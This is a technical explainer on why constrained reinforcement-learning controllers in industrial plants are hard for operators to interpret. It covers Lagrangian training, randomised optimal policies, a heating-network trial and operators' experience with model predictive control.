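# Understanding the decisions of constrained reinforcement-learning controllers in industrial plants

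## What is a constrained Markov decision process controller, and where does it sit in a plant?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical description of a task in which a controller makes a sequence of decisions to maximize reward while keeping certain costs under stated limits. In an industrial plant, the reward might be a low energy bill, and the costs might be emissions, wear on machines or time spent outside a temperature range. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, finds such a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator, so nobody writes its decision rule by hand. Operators, who supervise the running plant from a control room and can override its automatic controllers, can see that the controller started an engine or raised a temperature, but often they cannot see why.

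Formal CMDP controllers still appear uncommon in working plants. Much of the evidence on how operators understand automatic control therefore comes from related controllers: model predictive control, decision aids built on ordinary Markov decision processes, and learned controllers that handle limits through penalties or overrides. These differ in ways that affect what an explanation could contain.

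### The layers of plant control

The basic unit of plant control is the loop. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a US government handbook on protecting plant computers, describes its parts. A sensor measures a physical property, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the setpoint, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor carries out the controller's command. The controlled variable is the quantity that has to stay at its target or within a range, and the manipulated variable is the quantity that the controller sets directly.

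Most of these loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. A PID controller adds three terms: one proportional to the present error, one to the error accumulated so far, and one to how fast the error is changing. According to Skogestad's *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023), the first large continuous plants had one operator for each valve, which soon became impractical, and a general-purpose three-term controller reached the market in 1939. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) reports that most controllers in the chemical industry are still PID controllers, partly because a linear approximation is good enough near a steady state and partly because PID is easy to install. The loops often run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that also handle on/off logic,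 timing and counting.

Supervisory control sits above the loops and chooses their setpoints. One common tool is model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the plant to predict ahead. It solves an optimisation problem for the next moves, then repeats the calculation at the next sampling time. MPC became common in refining and petrochemicals at the end of the 1980s and spread more slowly elsewhere. Many plants do the same job with networks of simple elements built around PID loops. A further layer, real-time optimisation, can work out the most profitable setpoints from the prices of raw material, product and energy. Skogestad notes that industry usually has no such layer, so people work out the economics by hand or engineers build the economics into the control layer below.

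The operator does not belong to a single layer of the control hierarchy. The lecture slides *Supervisory control* show the operator as an alternative to either real-time optimisation or MPC, and note that manual control is still common. An operator uses the control-room screens to watch the process, change setpoints and adjust controller parameters. Hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, often independent of everything described so far, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold.

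Running the layers at different speeds keeps them from interfering with one another. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should respond 4 to 10 times more slowly than the one beneath it. After four time constants, a simple loop has completed 98.2 per cent of its move, so the upper layer can treat the setpoint as reached before changing it again. At a ratio of 3 or less, the layers start to interact and performance suffers. Because the control is layered, a valve opening can have explanations at two levels. For example, the loop opened the valve because the temperature was below its setpoint, and the supervisory controller had raised that setpoint a few minutes earlier for a separate reason.

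A learned controller can sit at several levels of a plant's control hierarchy. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes machine-learning components that supply setpoints in place of real-time optimisation, or a feedback law in place of MPC. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) covers research that uses reinforcement learning to tune PID loops, run batches and schedule setpoints. In one design from the survey, a learned agent sets the economic schedule and an MPC system below it enforces the constraints.

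### States, actions and policies

All of these are based on the Markov decision process (MDP). The state is a list of the quantities that matter at a given moment. In Bloor and colleagues' toy reactor example, it consists of the temperature and the concentration, each either low, medium or high. An action is a choice such as "high coolant flow". The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. For example, from medium temperature and medium concentration, high coolant flow leads to low temperature with probability 90 per cent and, because of some disturbance, leaves the state unchanged with probability 10 per cent. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. After each step the controller receives a reward, a single number that is higher when the plant operates better.

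A policy π is a rule that maps what the controller observes to an action or to probabilities of actions. Its value J(π) is the expected reward collected over time by following it. In an ordinary MDP, the only goal is to find the policy with the highest J(π).

A person can read and follow an interpretable policy directly, because it takes a form such as a short equation or a small decision tree. A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method after training to describe how a policy behaves, without changing the policy. That policy is often a neural network with many thousands of parameters, and the explanation may not be faithful to it.

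### Adding the limits

A CMDP keeps everything above and adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. For K constraints the task becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to C_k(π) ≤ d_k for every k = 1, …, K

Here C_k(π) is the expected cost of type k under policy π, and d_k is the limit on that cost. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) defines the optimal policy in two stages: the limits first determine a set of feasible policies, and the optimal policy is the one in that set with the highest expected reward. A constraint is binding when the policy reaches the cost limit and that limit lowers the reward it can achieve. The best policy in a CMDP may have to choose some of its actions at random, which an ordinary MDP never requires.

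The phrase "expected cost" hides a choice. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list three versions:

- Total cost adds up the cost until the task is complete. This suits a batch process, which has an end.
- Discounted cost multiplies the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is a number slightly below 1, so that later costs weigh less.
- Average cost is the long-run cost per step. It suits a plant that runs without stopping, and it matches the way people usually state limits, as in "no more than four starts a day".

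Discounting is the most common of the three in reinforcement learning and the hardest to interpret. For a controller that decides every 180 seconds, a γ of 0.99 puts most of the weight on roughly the next 100 decisions, or five hours. A limit meant to cover a whole day needs a γ of about 0.998. Operators can't easily convert a limit on discounted cost into hours or starts.

All three versions are expectations, which fit industrial practice badly. Suppose a limit allows a tank to be above 85 °C for 1 per cent of the time on average. A policy that keeps the tank below 85 °C for 99 days and above it for the whole of the hundredth satisfies that limit exactly. Bloor and colleagues say that satisfying constraints in expectation is "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". Their stricter formulation requires the state to be inside its permitted range with at least a stated probability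 at every time step. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also point out that some algorithms break the limits during learning and satisfy them only in the finished policy, which is a good reason to train in a simulator.

### Training with a price on each cost

The usual way of solving a CMDP with reinforcement learning turns the limits into prices. Each constraint k gets a Lagrange multiplier λ_k, a number that is never negative, and the training program works with a combined score:

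L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ_k λ_k (C_k(π) − d_k)

If a policy exceeds the limit on cost k, the bracketed term is positive and the score falls by λ_k for each unit above the limit. Training then proceeds in a loop.

1. Start with some policy and some value for each λ_k.
2. Hold the prices fixed and improve the policy, using any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on the adjusted reward "reward minus the sum of λ_k times cost k".
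3. Run the policy and measure each expected cost C_k(π).
4. Raise λ_k if the cost exceeds its limit and lower it otherwise, but never below zero. In symbols, λ_k becomes max(0, λ_k + η(C_k(π) − d_k)), where η is a small step size.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat until the policy and the prices settle.

Suppose a gas engine is limited to four starts a day and η is 0.1. If the current policy makes six starts a day, the penalty per start rises by 0.2, so the next round favors keeping the engine running more strongly. If the policy then makes only three, the penalty falls by 0.1. If the policy stays under four starts a day even without a penalty, the penalty drops to zero and the constraint doesn't affect the result. Otherwise the penalty settles near the value at which the policy just meets the limit. That final value is the reward the plant would gain, per unit of loosening, if the limit were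 loosened slightly.

In theory, the procedure converges to the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that this is because CMDPs have no duality gap, which means that the best score in the penalised problem equals the best reward in the original constrained one. Real training runs are finite, however, and can become unstable. Roy and colleagues found that when a policy takes a long time to learn to meet a constraint, the multiplier keeps growing until the policy updates are so large that they destabilise learning. They addressed this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always add up to one. A rescaled multiplier therefore has to be converted before anyone can read it as the penalty, in units of reward, for violating the constraint.

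### Three practices under one name

Engineers call a learned controller "constrained" in at least three situations, and only the formal CMDP matches the definition above. In a formal CMDP, the limit is part of the problem, and training finds the Lagrange multiplier, which is the weight given to that limit. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) trains a greenhouse controller this way and argues that the method suits farming because the limits there concern costs that build up over a long season. *Optimizing Control Actions Of A Control System Via Automatic Dimensionality Reduction* (Zadorojniy, 2021), an IBM patent application, describes a CMDP controller for a wastewater plant with limits on the nitrogen and phosphorus in the treated water. Its method first learns a constrained policy and its Lagrange multiplier, then looks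 for the few state variables that drive the actions of interest. Cutting thousands of variables to fewer than 10 or 20 makes the CMDP small enough to solve with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. The application describes a design, and its claims are not evidence that a plant has run on it.

In a looser practice, the engineer subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for every degree of overheating or every engine start, then trains a policy on an ordinary MDP. This reward has the same form as the adjusted reward in step 2 above, with hand-picked weights in place of the λ_k. But the problem includes no limits, so nobody can tell from the weights how often the trained policy will overheat the tank.

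Choosing those weights is hard. Roy and colleagues tested this on a simulated character that had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying off forbidden ground 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven values for each weight. With the marker requirement alone, every weight gave a policy that met it, and many of these policies also did the task well. With two requirements, 2 of the 49 combinations gave a policy that met both and did the task well. With all three, none of the 343 did. The setting was a video game and the grid of weights was coarse, so the exact counts will not carry over to a boiler house, but the search probably gets harder there too with each added requirement.

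Masks and overrides work outside the policy. A mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. A safety layer corrects the proposed action before it reaches the equipment. Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, used a safety layer to train agents live on a real home energy system. A fallback controller, which is simpler than the learned one, takes over when the learned one leaves its permitted range. These methods can enforce a rule at every step, which a limit on expected cost cannot do. However, according to the greenhouse study, step-by-step safety filters typically need a very precise model of the plant. With these methods, the action an operator sees may also differ from the one the policy proposed.

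Many industrial systems rely on penalties, on overrides, or on both together. A heating network in Germany shows what that looks like in practice.

### The ETA Research Factory heating network

The ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt is a test site with real industrial equipment. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe what happened when a learned controller ran the factory's high-temperature heating network. They formulate the task as an ordinary Markov decision process with a weighted reward, not as a formal CMDP, and use no Lagrange multiplier.

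Two combined heat and power units and a condensing boiler burn gas to make heat. The combined units also generate electricity, which the factory uses or sells to the grid. The controller can charge or discharge an active storage tank, but it cannot directly control the buffer tank that sits between the producers and consumers of heat. The network should deliver water at 70 °C when the factory is producing and at 55 °C when only the building needs heat. For safety, the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank must stay between 45 °C and 85 °C in production mode and between 40 °C and 85 °C in building mode.

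The controller works at the supervisory level and makes a decision every 180 seconds, or 480 times a day. It sets each of the two units and the boiler to off or one of two preset temperatures, and sets the storage tank to discharge, idle or charge. This gives 81 combinations. It observes the storage temperatures, the heat and electricity demand, the current energy prices, which machines are on and how long the two units have been running, but it has no forecasts. The PLC still controls the pumps, valves and local temperature loops.

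This system handles limits in three ways. First, the reward is a weighted sum that includes electricity, gas and maintenance costs, as well as penalties for temperature deviations, switching machines on, short runtimes and ending a training episode early. The engineers set the weights on the non-monetary terms using the plant's existing rule-based controller as a reference. Second, a mask stops the policy from switching off a heat and power unit until it has run for three hours, which is 60 decisions. Third, if the buffer tank leaves its temperature range, the PLC switches back to the rule-based controller until the temperature returns to that range.

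The three-hour rule shows how a limit can change when it is implemented in software. The manufacturer specifies a minimum *mean* runtime of three hours, which is a limit on an average and therefore something a CMDP can express. The mask imposes three hours on every run, which is stricter and much simpler to enforce. If an operator asked why a unit was still running at a bad time for electricity prices, the true answer might be "because of the mask", and the manufacturer's requirement would not fully justify it.

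The policy learned in a simulator that the engineers had calibrated against the real plant. Over a two-day check, the simulator's errors were 6 per cent for electrical energy and 5 per cent for gas. Lademann and colleagues compare the policy with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and three real days. In the table, security of supply is the shortfall below the target temperature, and system wear is given in hours of runtime, where longer is better.

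| Measure | Simulation, rule-based | Simulation, learned | Real plant, rule-based | Real plant, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs (ct/kWh, lower is better) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Security of supply (K, lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%, higher is better) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| System wear (h, higher is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
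| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh, lower is better) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Sum of reward (higher is better) | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut operating costs by 18 per cent and did better on every measure except wear, where the runtime fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4, not far above the minimum set by the mask. On the real plant it ran stably but lost most of that advantage. It cost slightly more than the rules it replaced, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. The trial lasted only three days and the two controllers started from different tank temperatures, so the small differences in cost and wear deserve little weight, but the gap in security of supply is harder to dismiss.

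In both simulation and the real plant, the controller kept the active storage on all the time, switched it frequently between charging and discharging, and never started the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues interpret this as a way of adding thermal inertia, which steadies the temperature but makes no use of swings in the electricity price. They attribute the behaviour mainly to the missing forecasts, the weighting of the reward combined with its delay, and a discount factor that gives too little weight to the future. They knew the reward and the simulator in detail, but they did not test this explanation by changing one cause at a time.

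An operator on shift would have seen only the controller's behaviour. That behaviour differs fundamentally from the rule-based controller's, and Lademann and colleagues expect this to reduce acceptance. They also doubt that explaining individual actions would be enough, because even a controller that performs well can run a plant in a pattern its operators do not recognise.

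## Why is a learned constrained policy hard for an operator to inspect?

A learned controller can be hard for operators to understand even without constraints. Its policy is a neural network with no readable steps, and it may act on delayed effects or on measurements no longer on the screen. Constraints add to the difficulty because they apply to long-run totals and because the best policy that satisfies them may choose some actions at random. Most of the evidence for this added difficulty comes from mathematical results about constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) and from small simulations. It shows what an operator cannot work out from the control-room screens, but not how often this causes problems during a shift.

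### Difficulties common to all learned controllers

An operator who wants to know why a PID loop opened a valve can look at one error and three terms. A neural-network policy instead computes its action from every measurement at once, through several layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. The intermediate values need not correspond to anything an engineer would recognise, such as a heat balance or a safety margin. A large number of inputs makes the policy even harder to inspect. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of a data centre's cooling system, which has so many sensors and actuators that traditional learning algorithms struggle with it.

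Industrial reinforcement learning usually treats each manipulated variable as an anonymous coordinate, one number in a list, as Zong, Jia and He (2026) point out in *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes*. The policy has to learn from data which measurements that number affects, in which direction and after what delay. Equipment descriptions and operating procedures often state these relations in words, but the policy's version of them is in its weights, where nobody can look it up. Zong and colleagues propose using a language model to extract the relations from the documents before training, in a form that people can check, but this is a hypothesis and they report no results.

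The purpose of an action can be hard to see because its effects are delayed. One action may affect several later measurements, so a valve may move now to prevent a high temperature half an hour from now. The benefit can also be very small. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the few formal CMDP controllers in working plants. The controller was trained to manage combustion using only historical operating data and a simulator learned from that data, and was deployed in four large coal-fired power stations in China. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52, 0.31 and 0.48 per cent at three load settings, over about 60 minutes. An operator who watches a single adjustment is unlikely to see on a gauge whether it helped.

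Some important conditions in a plant are not measured by any sensor. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention wear in motors and build-up in pipes, which look like slow drift or randomness in the controller's data. Engineers usually respond by giving the policy a stack of recent measurements or by using a recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one decision to the next. In both designs, the same readings on the screen can lead to different actions on different days because the readings in the hours before were different.

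A controller's memory is hard to read even when it is simple. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, study controllers that switch among a small number of modes. Each mode has a table of actions, and another table lists the observations that cause a switch to a different mode. These tables can be enormous even when a diagram of the modes looks clear. The switching tables make it hard to see why the controller changed its behaviour. Azeem and colleagues consider them the more serious problem because they are even larger than the action tables and earlier research had not found a way to make them explainable. When they rewrote the tables as small decision trees, they could read off rules such as "move south at first" and "at some point turn east, then north, then west", but they still had to work out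 by hand that the controller was going in circles.

### Limits that apply to totals

Anyone can check a fixed alarm by comparing the tank's temperature with a threshold, such as 85 °C. A CMDP limit applies to the policy as a whole rather than to any single action, so a fifth engine start today doesn't violate an average limit of four a day if other days have fewer.

Engineers can at least make the constraint totals easier to understand. Roy and colleagues use cost functions that equal 1 when a named event happens and 0 otherwise, so each limit is the share of time that event is allowed to happen. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend counting violations separately for each constraint, alongside any combined figure. People can use these numbers to judge the controller's record, but not to justify the action it has just taken.

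A stronger reason why single actions are hard to check comes from theory. In an ordinary MDP, one can judge an action by adding its immediate reward to the best value obtainable from the next state. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that this dynamic programming principle does not in general hold under constraints. All states share one cost allowance, so the cost that the policy may incur in one state depends on how much it incurs in all the others.

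The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a small example. A system starts in state L or state R, and only its first step counts. The aim is to maximise one score while keeping the average of a second from falling below zero. In R the system earns 1 on both scores. In L it can stay, which earns nothing, or move to R, which earns 1 on the first score and loses 1 on the second. If a fraction β of runs start in L, and β is more than half, the best policy stays in L with probability (2β − 1)/β. It stays a third of the time when 60 per cent of runs start in L, three quarters of the time when 80 per cent do, and always when all of them do.

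L is the same in all these cases, so an operator cannot tell which action is right by studying L alone. The right action depends on how much of the cost allowance the runs that start in R leave unused. Engineers therefore have to solve the CMDP again whenever the distribution of starting conditions changes (Tercan, 2025, *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*). In a plant that runs continuously under a limit on average cost, the starting point usually stops mattering, but the states still share one allowance.

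One remedy is to include the running total of each cost in the state the policy observes. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) does this and penalises every run that goes over a limit. A screen could then show that a batch has used 70 per cent of its wear allowance. However, the remedy can change the task. If the penalty is infinite, every run has to respect the limits, which is stricter than a limit on the average and can reduce reward.

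### What happens to the prices

Lagrangian training puts a price on each cost, and operators could learn something from those prices. The finished controller normally does not contain them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a price enters the training of the policy network, through a combined advantage:

A_L(s, a) = A_R(s, a) − λ A_C(s, a)

A_R is the extra reward that action a brings in state s, compared with the policy's usual behaviour there, and A_C is the corresponding extra cost. The training program adjusts the weights so that actions with a positive combined advantage become more likely. After many adjustments, the same weights determine both how the policy responds to plant conditions and how strongly it avoids each cost. The engineers then install the network without λ, which stays in the training program.

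*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) describes a policy trained to follow power demand while controlling inlet and outlet temperatures. Early in training, the policy followed demand closely but violated the constraints. As the constraint multipliers grew, it learned to respect the constraints and followed demand only when that was feasible. An operator who saw only the finished policy would notice that the plant sometimes fell short of demand, but would have no sign that a constraint was the reason.

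Displaying the final multiplier would give an operator limited help because it is one number for the whole policy, the same in every state. It may also not match the policy the network has learned, because multipliers can oscillate during training. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel reduced these swings by adding proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier's update, as in a PID controller. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) measured the mismatch in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a small simulated task and 400,000 short training runs. At about run 382,000, the multiplier crossed the value at which the best policy changes, but the learned policy did not change until about run 390,000. An engineer who stopped training between those runs would have saved a multiplier that did not match the policy.

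A few methods keep using the multiplier after training. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one that updates it from episode to episode at deployment, in simulated navigation and movement tasks. On average, the multiplier peaked at 0.25 to 0.46 of its permitted maximum, within the first three episodes in most tasks, and then declined slowly. A control room could display the multiplier, but it would need to show the permitted maximum beside it, because that maximum was 1 in one task and 30 in two others.

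### When a different limit starts to bind

Operators will probably notice prices indirectly, when the controller reverses an action for no visible reason. Suppose a plant can raise steam with either of two burners, and each earns 100 an hour. Burner 1 causes 2 units of wear and 1 unit of nitrogen oxides, while burner 2 causes 1 unit of wear and 2 of nitrogen oxides. At first only the wear limit binds, so the price is 10 per unit of wear and zero for nitrogen oxides. Burner 1 is then worth 100 − 20 = 80 and burner 2 is worth 100 − 10 = 90, so the controller uses burner 2.

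The average for nitrogen oxides then slowly rises to its own limit, and a penalty on them starts to increase. At a penalty of 9.9, burner 2 still scores higher than burner 1, by 70.2 to 70.1. At 10.1 it scores lower, by 69.8 to 69.9, and the controller switches to burner 1, even though steam demand and pressure have not changed. The operator sees at most a slightly higher emissions average before the controller does the opposite of what it has done all week.

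Whether this can happen during a shift depends on the type of controller. Model predictive control solves its problem afresh at every step, so the set of binding constraints can change at any time. The same is true of a learned controller that updates its multipliers while running. An ordinary CMDP policy has frozen weights and fixed multipliers, so a newly binding limit affects its actions only after engineers retrain it. A frozen policy can still reverse abruptly when conditions change how much an action adds to a constrained quantity. With multipliers fixed at 10 for wear and 9 for nitrogen oxides, burner 2 has a value of 72 and burner 1 has 71, so the policy chooses burner 2. If warm air raises burner 2's nitrogen oxides from 2 units to 2.2, its value drops to 70.2 and the policy switches to burner 1.

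Engineers may not notice the reversal in their performance figures. The two burners are worth the same at the moment of the switch, so the value of the best choice changes smoothly while the choice itself changes abruptly. Shwartz and Altman (1991) established conditions under which the optimal value of a CMDP varies continuously with the discount factor. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2006), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a way to examine how the optimal cost and the optimal policy respond to changes in the constraints. Operators deal with the policy, whose actions may change abruptly even when the optimal value changes smoothly.

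Calvo-Fullana and colleagues deliberately built an extreme case in which a simulated agent moves among three locations. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of the first two, and it earns reward for time at the third. The policy takes the current multipliers as input, and the program keeps updating them during operation. While the multiplier for the first location was below 1, the agent always left that location at once. When the multiplier passed 1, in run 989 of 1,000, the agent began to stay there every time. Neither behaviour meets the requirements by itself, and the agent meets them only by alternating between the two over many runs. An observer who judged the agent at any one moment would conclude that it was doing the task wrongly.

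### Why the best policy may have to be random

In an unconstrained Markov decision process (MDP), a policy never needs to choose actions at random, because it can always take the action with the highest long-run value, or either one if two tie.

This argument may not hold when there are constraints. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many deterministic policies, which assign one fixed action to each state. Each has its own average reward and cost. The limit will usually fall between two of those costs, so one policy stays below the limit and the next exceeds it. A policy that mixes actions at random can meet the limit exactly and collect more reward than any deterministic policy that respects it. Roy and colleagues cite Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs for the general result that deterministic policies are not always enough.

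The number of constraints limits how much randomness a policy needs. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a policy with K constraints never needs to randomise in more than K states. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that under every fixed policy the system settles into a single recurring set of states. A plant model with 10,000 states and three limits therefore needs to randomise in at most three states, and an operator could in principle have a list of them. For discounted costs, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies that randomise only a limited number of times along any run. It also shows that, with K constraints, a policy that ignores the past needs at most K more actions than a non-random one. However, such a policy may have to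 choose at random again every time the system returns to the same state. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses Altman's theorems to derive a similar bound for assigning patients to treatments, where people already expect random assignment.

These bounds describe exact solutions, and a trained network can be random in far more places. Many algorithms keep the policy random throughout training so that it explores. An operator cannot tell whether a particular variation in the controller's actions comes from exploration or from a limit. Engineers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable action, but this may also remove the mixing that kept the policy on its limit.

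Continuous measurements can also make a policy hard to inspect. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that deterministic optimal policies exist in a class of CMDPs with atomless transitions, meaning that no single next state has a positive probability. Such a policy can rely on natural variation in the plant instead of choosing actions at random. For example, a fluctuation in the second decimal place of a temperature can decide which action comes next. An operator reading a rounded display could find this policy just as unpredictable as a randomized one.

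Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, allow only deterministic policies because they consider randomised ones harder to interpret and implement. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues similarly that, in engineering applications, controlled pseudorandom numbers would make a random decision reproducible but would not solve the problems of accountability and explanation. However, the best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best randomised one. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for all large problems.

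### A machine with two settings

Even a machine with a single state shows the difficulty. Each hour it runs in one of two settings. "Eco" earns 6 and causes no wear, and "boost" earns 10 and causes 1 unit of wear. Long-run average wear may be at most 0.25 units per hour.

Let p be the fraction of hours in boost. The average reward is 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p, and the average wear is p. The reward rises with p, so the best choice is the largest fraction the limit allows, p = 0.25, which gives an average reward of 7. The state is the same every hour, so a policy that depends only on the current state can reach this fraction only by boosting with probability 0.25 each hour.

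With a price λ on wear, the combined score is:

L(p, λ) = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.25) = 6 + 0.25λ + (4 − λ)p

The best response is to boost all the time if λ is below 4, because the last term then grows with p, and to stay in eco if λ is above 4. At λ = 4 the last term is zero and every value of p scores 7, which is also the best reward in the constrained problem. As usual for a multiplier, this λ is also the reward gained per unit of extra wear allowed, so loosening the limit from 0.25 to 0.26 would raise the reward from 7 to 7.04.

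At λ = 4, an hour of boost is worth 10 − 4 × 1 = 6, and an hour of eco is also worth 6. Because these values are equal, they can't tell an operator why the machine boosted in a particular hour. It did so because the limit leaves room for boost in a quarter of all hours and a random draw picked this one. The multiplier doesn't determine that fraction either, since always boosting and never boosting also score 7 at λ = 4. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state the general rule that every optimal policy maximises the score at the optimal multipliers, but other policies can maximise it too.

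The random policy would also look erratic. It boosts twice in an average eight-hour shift, but about one shift in ten would have no boosts and about one in nine would have four or more, even if the machine's condition stayed the same. Checking the limit from records would be slow. If a faulty policy boosted 30 per cent of the time instead of 25, an observer would need about 300 hours of data before the excess reached two standard deviations.

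| Policy | Average reward per hour | Average wear per hour | Meets the limit? | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always eco | 6 | 0 | Yes | None |
| Always boost | 10 | 1 | No | None |
| Boost with probability 0.25 | 7 | 0.25 | Yes | None |
| Boost every fourth hour | 7 | 0.25 | Yes | Position in a four-hour cycle |

The best fixed action is eco, which earns 6, a seventh less than the attainable reward. A schedule that boosts every fourth hour earns (6 + 6 + 6 + 10)/4 = 7 and involves no chance, so an operator can predict it exactly. But it needs a memory of past hours, which a policy based only on the current state does not have. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a round-robin policy of this type is optimal for long-run averages when there is a single constraint.

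A multiplier λ that keeps changing during operation can supply the memory. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret it as a record of how far the controller has fallen behind on a requirement. Suppose the machine boosts whenever λ is below 4, and λ changes each hour by that hour's wear minus 0.25. If λ starts at 3.9, the machine boosts for an hour and λ rises to 4.65. Three hours of eco lower it to 4.4, 4.15 and then 3.9, and the machine boosts again. An operator who could see λ and knew the threshold of 4 could predict every boost. In a plant with thousands of states, the threshold would generally differ between states, so the operator could not predict the controller's decisions from λ alone.

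## What do operators want to know, and what happens when they cannot find out?

Operators have used model predictive control (MPC), a type of constrained optimiser, since the 1980s, so they have far more experience with it than with learned controllers. Engineers, consultants and interface designers have described what operators ask about MPC and what they do when they get no answer. Most of this evidence comes from worked examples, plant visits and professional judgement, with very few counts, but accounts from different decades agree on the main points.

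To an operator, MPC resembles a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) controller because it trades off several limits at once. It may let one quantity leave its target to protect another, and it may move a valve because of something in a part of the plant the operator isn't watching. It also works at the supervisory level, where the operator can usually switch it off.

MPC recalculates its predictions at every step, so software can display where a temperature is heading and which limits the controller has reached. A trained CMDP policy normally produces only the next action. Operators' difficulties with MPC will therefore probably carry over to learned controllers, but the remedies will transfer less well because most of them display something that MPC already calculates.

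### A correct move that looks like a mistake

*Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the problem with the dryer of a paper machine. The controller adjusts the steam pressures in dryer sections 4 and 5 (the manipulated variables) to control the paper's moisture (the controlled variables) at the size press (partway through the machine) and at the reel, where the finished paper collects.

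Under single-loop control, one loop adjusts section 4 steam to control size-press moisture, and another adjusts section 5 steam to control reel moisture. When a disturbance pushes both moistures off target, the first loop brings size-press moisture back, but the second drives its steam pressure to the upper limit and reel moisture stays off target. An operator can easily understand the problem because one pressure is at its limit and the moisture paired with it is off target.

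When section 5 steam reaches the same limit, MPC instead keeps raising section 4 steam after size-press moisture has returned to its target, because paper that is drier at the size press is also drier at the reel. This leaves size-press moisture below its target but brings reel moisture closer to its target.

Some invented numbers show how the controller settles on a compromise. Suppose that, with section 5 at its limit and size-press moisture exactly on target, reel moisture is 1 percentage point too high. Each extra unit of section 4 steam lowers size-press moisture by 1 point and reel moisture by half a point. If the controller adds u units, the errors are −u at the size press and 1 − 0.5u at the reel. An MPC that weights them equally minimises:

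u² + (1 − 0.5u)²

The minimum is at u = 0.4, which leaves the size press 0.4 points too dry and the reel 0.8 points too wet. The sum of squared errors falls from 1 to 0.8. If the engineers had given the reel error four times the weight, the minimum would be at u = 1, with the size press 1 point too dry and the reel 0.5 points too wet.

Forbes and colleagues say that some operators will understand the result at once but many will not. To someone used to single loops, the controller seems to have overreacted and pushed a good measurement off target. To see that the move is correct, the operator needs to know three things that a plot of size-press moisture does not show: that section 5 steam is at its limit, that section 4 steam also affects the reel, and roughly how much the engineers care about each error.

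The dryer has only two inputs and two outputs, and larger controllers are harder to understand. Garg and Srinivasan (2024), in *Potential for Explainability in Industrially Deployed MPC*, describe an operator who runs an upstream part of a process while MPC accounts for a few downstream variables. The operator may mistake correct behaviour for a malfunction and switch to manual control. The process then drifts from its best operating point, costs rise, and the operator has more work. This is a general account in a conference abstract, without incident records, so it supports the dryer example but does not show how often operators make this mistake.

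Operators can also cause surprising moves themselves. If someone removes a variable from a large MPC, for instance after a sensor fails, the controller optimises again with the remaining variables, and several valves may move at once. Forbes and colleagues point out that these moves may be correct or may be an unwanted effect of an unusual operating mode. The operator has to decide which, often while dealing with the failed sensor.

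### Screens full of numbers

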